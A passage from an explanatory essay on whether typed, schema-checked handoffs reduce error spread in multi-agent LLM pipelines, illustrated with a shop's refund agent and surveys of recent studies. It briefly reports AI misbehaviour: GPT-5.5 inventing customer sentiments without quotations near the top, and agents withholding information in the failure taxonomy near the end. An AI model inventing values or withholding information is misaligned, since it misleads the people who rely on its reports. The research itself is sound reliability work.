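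An evidence field is more useful to an inspector. The shop could require a quotation from the customer's message beside each value, and have code check that the message contains it. This would have exposed GPT-5.5's invented sentiments, which stood next to "no quote available". *PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used a similar check when extracting data from web pages. Its system looked for missing fields, values that didn't appear in the source and values that broke the schema's rules, then had the model correct them. Accuracy rose from 19–26% to 83–91% across five models, but the three checks ran together, so each one's contribution is unclear. Code can confirm that a quotation appears in the message, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the value.

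A free-text note can hold almost anything, including the $20 owed for the jug. But it also lets in the unstructured text that the fixed fields had kept out, and no query can check its contents. The shop can limit this problem by allowing a note only when `action` is "escalate". If 5% of a thousand claims have notes, someone can read all 50 in under an hour.

Another option is to let the next stage request the information it needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of up to 64 service decisions and another agent the code to look up. With messages limited to 64 tokens, two Qwen models were right in all 100 cases when the second agent sent the code first, and in 74 when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit. A compact encoding of the table removed this advantage. A smaller model, Gemma, often failed to send the code and did no better with this method. Requests between stages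 also make separate testing harder, because a stage's input depends on what it requests.

The most thorough repair is to revise the schema. Here the shop could record a decision for each item:

```
Decision { items: list of
             { item: text,
               action: approve | deny | escalate,
               amount: number,
               clause_id: text,
               quote: text } }
```

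The jug and the blender now get separate decisions, and every field except the quotation is as easy to check as before. But the next customer may want a replacement jug instead of money, so the shop should regularly read the claims marked "other" or "escalate" and look for missing fields.

An LLM can help revise schemas, but the measured gains are modest. Shrimal and colleagues had an LLM rewrite schemas after seeing extraction errors, mostly by reorganizing fields and improving their descriptions. Without the extra checks, the new schemas raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points on retail conversations and by 6 to 8 points on web pages. Performance peaked after five or six rounds and then fell, perhaps because the schemas had begun to fit the test examples too closely. The system also generates code that converts each new object back to the original schema so that older software keeps working. This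 conversion drops any fact that the original schema has no field for, so the gains must come from clearer fields, not new content.

If the shop does add `items` to the schema, it has to update its queries, the last stage and the 200 reference decisions. Last month's records will still have one action per claim, so a rise in partial refunds may only mean that the agent can now record them. Saving the schema version with every object lets the inspector tell old records from new ones.

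## Do errors spread less when stages exchange typed objects?

An error in one stage becomes part of the next stage's input, so an agent can be unreliable even when each of its stages is reliable. If each of the refund agent's four stages is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and no later stage repairs them, the whole agent is right in about 81% of cases.

Now add a check after each stage. It catches a share `c` of the stage's errors and reruns the stage once, and the retry is also right 95% of the time:

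```
One stage with a check = 0.95 + 0.05 × c × 0.95

No check     0.9500^4 ≈ 81%
c = 0.2      0.9595^4 ≈ 85%
c = 0.8      0.9880^4 ≈ 95%
```

The calculation favors the check because it assumes that the check never rejects a correct output, and that a model which misread a message once is no more likely than usual to misread it again.

A schema check catches only errors of form, so its `c` can't exceed the share of errors that are of that kind.

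### How many errors are errors of form?

In some older systems, parsing problems caused many of the failures, including about 38% of the task failures that Mulian and colleagues reported for IBM's CUGA. If parsing problems caused the same share of failures at each of the refund agent's stages, a schema check with one retry would raise the agent's success rate from 81% to about 88%.

Newer models make far fewer formatting errors. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) presents the same tools to agents through different schemas and counts how often a model picks the right action but writes it in the wrong form. These errors were concentrated in earlier model generations, and three newer open-weight models made almost none. One schema design instead led to wrong arguments that raised no error. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026)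 reports a similar pattern for agents that had to write a plan in a fixed schema. Formatting failures caused most of the accuracy loss in weaker models, while the strongest models followed the schema and lost accuracy only because of the plan itself.

Constrained decoding reduces the share further, since it leaves almost no malformed output for a later check to find. This isn't always an improvement, because masking can turn an error that a check would have caught into a valid but wrong value, as it did with the blender's `wrong_item`.

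### What one wrong value does

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much damage a valid but wrong value causes. Agents answered requests with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After the model wrote its first tool call, the test software changed one argument to another valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, then ran the call. The agent could notice the mistake only from the result. Gurram compared each run with an unaltered run of the same task and model.

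Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the change raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Some models often made no tool call or wrote calls that failed validation, which left little for the change to affect. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

However, agents sometimes recover from an error. In that group, they solved 277 tasks without the change and still solved 91 of those with it. They must have repeated the call with the right value, because Gurram's scoring required it. The models were old and the prompt omitted the tools' parameter schemas, so current agents may recover more often.

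A panel of three LLM judges almost missed the effect, finding an increase in wrong answers of only 2.5 points on the same 1,085 pairs. The judges compared each answer with a task description, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which didn't contain the right temperature. A check on meaning therefore needs the right values or a way to compute them.

### Twelve facts over six handoffs

Typed objects might still protect correct values as they pass from stage to stage. Zeng (2026) tested this in *Faithful, Not Corrective* with a version of the telephone game. A program wrote short briefs about software migrations, incidents and deliveries, each with 12 invented facts such as an owner's name, a deadline or a prohibition. A model rewrote each brief in one of five formats. Each of the next five calls received only the previous message and had to restate it in full in the same format. A strong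 model then answered 12 questions from each message, and code compared its answers with the original facts.

When a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, relayed the messages, the format hardly mattered, and every format kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six hops. JSON kept 99.8%. Prose kept all of them when the model was instructed to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, and these messages were 26% shorter than the JSON ones. In most formats, the few losses occurred when the model first converted the brief. Only free prose, written without the instruction to be exact, kept losing facts after the first hop, and it lost just 0.4 percentage points by the last.

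Zeng then required the strong relay to explain at each hop which item was most urgent before passing on the brief. Messages grew by 24–53%, but recall changed by less than 2 points.

The format mattered much more with a weak relay, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. This table shows the share of facts whose original wording was still in the message:

| Format | After one hop | After six hops |
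|---|---|---|
| Prose, with the instruction to be exact | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| JSON with six fixed fields | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Subject, predicate and object on each line | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Key and value on each line | 72.5% | 59.3% |

The small model lost many facts while converting prose into JSON, but few afterward. Zeng suggests that the fixed fields gave every fact a stable place. When the model chose its own keys in the key-value format, it lost facts about three times as fast. But only JSON had a fixed schema, so the model's familiarity with JSON could also explain the result. Even after six hops, JSON hadn't overtaken exact prose, and the refund agent has only three handoffs.

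In the last experiment, Zeng used code to replace the owner's name with another plausible name after the third hop of the weak relay, then continued the chain both with and without the change. Three hops later, the wrong name was still present in 83–100% of the altered chains, depending on the format (97% for JSON). The correct name survived about as often in the unaltered chains. The error did no detectable damage to the other 11 facts in any format. Zeng concludes that structure provides "a faithful, error-localizing channel, not an error-correcting code".

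The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. JSON corrected nothing, but no format could have corrected this error, because nothing else in the brief revealed who the owner was. Errors also stayed local in prose, as far as the test could detect. The results rule out a loss of more than 13 points on the other facts for free prose, and almost any loss for JSON. JSON may therefore be safer, but Zeng didn't detect a difference.

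The relays also only copied facts, whereas most stages use them. In the earlier case of the late claim recorded as 26 days, one wrong field led to two more and a payment, even though every stage passed on exactly what it had.

Stages that shorten a message can also weaken its contents. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) follows a fixed restriction through a handoff. When the model compressed the message but kept the schema, the restriction stayed intact in 72% of 72 handoffs. In the rest, a field was missing or the wording was weaker, for example a caveat instead of a ban.

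### When the model retypes a table

A dozen facts are easy to copy, but agents often handle much more data. Hoang, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, studied a travel agent that gets lists of flights from search tools and presents them to the user. The model had to write out each list as a Markdown table, as JSON, or as an object that followed an enforced schema. In all three formats, it corrupted 11–13% of the values, for example by changing times, shortening names or omitting rows. The enforced schema helped with the longest lists, which the model cut short or failed to finish in the other two formats, but it took 1.5 times as long.

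To fix this, Hoang sent the search results straight to the user's screen, next to the model's text. No model retyped the values, so they could not change. The user also got the list 3.8 times faster than with Markdown.

In a later study, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), users narrowed the list over several turns with requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version of the agent, the model kept the list in its context and wrote out the new table each time. In the other, the list stayed in storage, the model wrote only the arguments for a filter, and code selected the rows. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first version got every value right in 45.7% of 339 turns and the second in 92.3%.

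The size of the table explains most of the gap. When the model rewrote the list, it was fully right 83% of the time with a starting table of 5 rows and 6% of the time with 100 rows. The filtering version made no mistakes in that test. The compounding arithmetic applies here too, because a table with 100 rows and 15 fields has 1,500 values:

```
0.999^1500 ≈ 22%
```

A model that copied each value correctly 99.9% of the time would get the whole table right only 22% of the time. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the rewriting version's overall score to 72% but cost five times as much per turn.

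In the rewriting version, each table became the input for the next turn, so a failure in one turn made a failure in the next more likely. In the filtering version, code started from the stored records every turn. Most of its remaining failures occurred because the model misunderstood a request and wrote the wrong filter, which could still be a valid one.

Both versions used typed records, but only one required the model to copy them out. The shop can apply this by having the reading stage output only an `order_id` and a `reason`, and having code look up the amount and the delivery date. The model might still write the wrong order number, but code can check that the order belongs to the customer. This is an advantage over prose, because code would have to extract the order number from a paragraph before it could look up the order.

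### Checks between stages

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested whether checks should come between stages or at the end. Their pipeline had a researcher that extracted figures from company filings, an analyst that calculated changes and ratios, a writer that turned these into a report, and a reviewer that checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings. The agents passed each other free text. After the first stage, Singh and Pawar used code to alter 346 figures across 140 questions, changing most of the figures by 15–40%.

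Errors became harder to detect as the text passed from stage to stage. Without access to the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output but 50.9% in the final report. Code that compared the numbers with reference data found 91.9% and 67.1%, respectively.

Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and placed a numerical check after each of the first three stages. When a check found a wrong figure, it added a correction for the next agent. With these checks, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 60.7% without checks and 58.4% with one check at the end.

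The comparison with the final check is unfair because that check ran after the last agent had finished and could not correct anything. In the first experiment, a similar check found about two-thirds of the errors in the final report. If the final check could have sent the report back for repair, the gap would probably have been much smaller.

The published probabilities that an error escapes each check are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. These treat all 346 errors as if they were still present at every check, although many had already gone. Dividing by the errors that remained gives lower figures for the later checks:

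| Check after | Caught, of all errors | Still present | Escaped, of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 22% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 26% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 57% |

By this estimate, the calculations made errors only slightly harder to catch, while the narrative made them much harder to catch. Checking early still makes sense, but the last check is much more useful than the 89.3% figure suggests.

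Singh and Pawar didn't test typed handoffs and leave open whether they would work as well as checks. Typed fields should at least make corrections more reliable. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent left out the correct one. With a typed field, code could overwrite the wrong value.

All of this depended on having the right figures to compare with, which the shop lacks for fields such as the customer's reason.

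### Two systems that validate as they go

*Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines* (Asthana, DeLuca and Patel, 2026) describes an IBM Research system that checks every stage's output against a schema before saving it. If the check fails, the system reruns only that stage. The researchers compared it with a single prompt and with a fixed sequence of the same stages, in which a failure meant rerunning the failed stage and everything after it. The tasks were diagnosing a fault in a computer cluster and debugging a program. To trigger a retry, they removed a required field from one stage's output.

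| Setup | Tokens, normal run | Tokens, retry |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: single prompt | 904 | 904 |
| Diagnosis: fixed sequence | 2,553 | 1,632 |
| Diagnosis: retry one stage | 2,716 | 436 |
| Debugging: single prompt | 703 | 703 |
| Debugging: fixed sequence | 2,181 | 933 |
| Debugging: retry one stage | 2,225 | 460 |

Retrying one stage is clearly better than rerunning the rest of the sequence, but the staged system still uses more tokens than a single prompt. Even if every diagnosis failed once, the staged system would use 3,152 tokens in total and the single prompt 1,808. Without the planted fault, only 2 of 100 stage outputs failed the schema check in the diagnosis task, and none of 40 in the debugging task.

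The experiment doesn't show whether errors spread, since all three setups gave the right answer every time. A missing field is also an error that a schema check is sure to find. Asthana and colleagues suggest that a person could correct a wrong value in the saved record and resume from there, but they didn't test this.

Chaves, Novais and Calvache (2026), in *Scaffold, Fill, Verify*, describe a commercial product that checks more than the form of its outputs. Their company, Digibee, uses LLMs to build pipelines that connect business software. The old builder had one agent write the whole pipeline and then repair it. In the new one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 plans the steps and Claude Haiku 5.5 fills in each step separately. A validator checks the result, and the real engine runs it with simulated outside services. The system sends each error back to the step that caused it and keeps a repair only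 if nothing else gets worse.

In late October, the new builder produced a working pipeline 11.9 percentage points more often than the old one. A pipeline counted as working if it was valid and ran without an error, even if it didn't do what the customer wanted. By mid-November, the developers had given the old builder more attempts at correction, and both builders succeeded in at least 92% of cases on every test set. The new builder's remaining advantage was that it cost 74.2% less on the development cases and took 61.9% less time.

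The validator rejected correct references to global variables because it couldn't look them up. It also accepted an error code written as a decimal, which the engine rejected only when that step ran. During development, repairing everything the validator flagged introduced errors into correct steps. False alarms can therefore add errors, which the opening calculation didn't account for.

Chaves and colleagues report one observation that favors typed interfaces. References to missing or wrong data became much rarer when the model filling in a step was given the actual output schemas of the earlier steps instead of descriptions of them. They base this on their experience during development and give no figures.

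### False confidence in clean fields

Typed objects could also make errors spread more easily, because a bare number carries none of the hedges that might have led the next stage to check it. Shi and colleagues found that a signal of uncertainty made the next model less overconfident. This shows that losing such signals matters, but not that a typed field loses more of them than a sentence would.

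Prose can also create false confidence. In an example from Singh and Pawar, the researcher overstates Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion, the analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from that figure, and the writer blames the increase on supply chain disruptions. The writer's explanation is more convincing than the original number. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a forecasting pipeline, where later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier stages had found real evidence. This example is a single case and doesn't isolate the effect of the message format.

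Nobody seems to have measured whether a later stage accepts a wrong value more readily from a typed field than from a hedged sentence. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) studies whether requirements survive a handoff, and includes one pipeline that passes free text and another that passes JSON, with no checks in either. Researchers could adapt this design by planting wrong values in both pipelines, keeping the first stage's doubts in half of the prose messages, and counting how often the next stage questions the value.

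Until then, the shop can record where a value came from. A `source` field could show whether the delivery date came from the courier, the customer or the model's estimate, and code should fill it in wherever possible. The agent could then send a claim to staff if the date is an estimate and close to the deadline.

Whether agents question their inputs also depends on their instructions and the pipeline's structure. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarizes MAS-FIRE, a study that planted faults in three multi-agent systems. When one agent had instructions to accept whatever another told it, the systems' robustness score was 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, perhaps because GPT-5 follows instructions more strictly. MetaGPT, whose agents exchange documents in set formats, scored zero on this fault. Linear pipelines were generally very vulnerable,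 while designs that revisit earlier work scored 79–91%.

### How many failures start between agents?

Better handoffs can prevent only the failures that arise in them. The usual source for that share is MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems, which Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed from runs of seven popular frameworks. An early version put 36.94% of failures in the category "inter-agent misalignment", according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and researchers still often write that over a third of failures arise between agents. In the later version, based on more than 1,600 runs, the share is about 32%:

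| Failure between agents | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Action doesn't match the agent's reasoning | 13.2% |
| Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| Agent fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Conversation restarts unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| Agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Agent withholds information | 0.85% |

Typed handoffs would probably prevent only a small share of these failures, since the most common one is a mismatch within a single agent. Required fields should help most when an agent withholds information, but that accounts for less than 1% of failures. They may also prompt an agent to ask for a missing detail, if the schema lets a field stay empty. Even if schemas completely fixed both withholding and failure to ask, they would remove under 8% of failures. The runs come from older models, so the shares may be different today.

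Cemri, Pan and colleagues doubt that standard message formats would solve the problem, because agents often misjudge what other agents need to know. Another 23.5% of failures involved stopping too early or checking the work badly or not at all. According to Meiklejohn, adding a check on whether the result met the task's overall goal improved performance by 15.6%.
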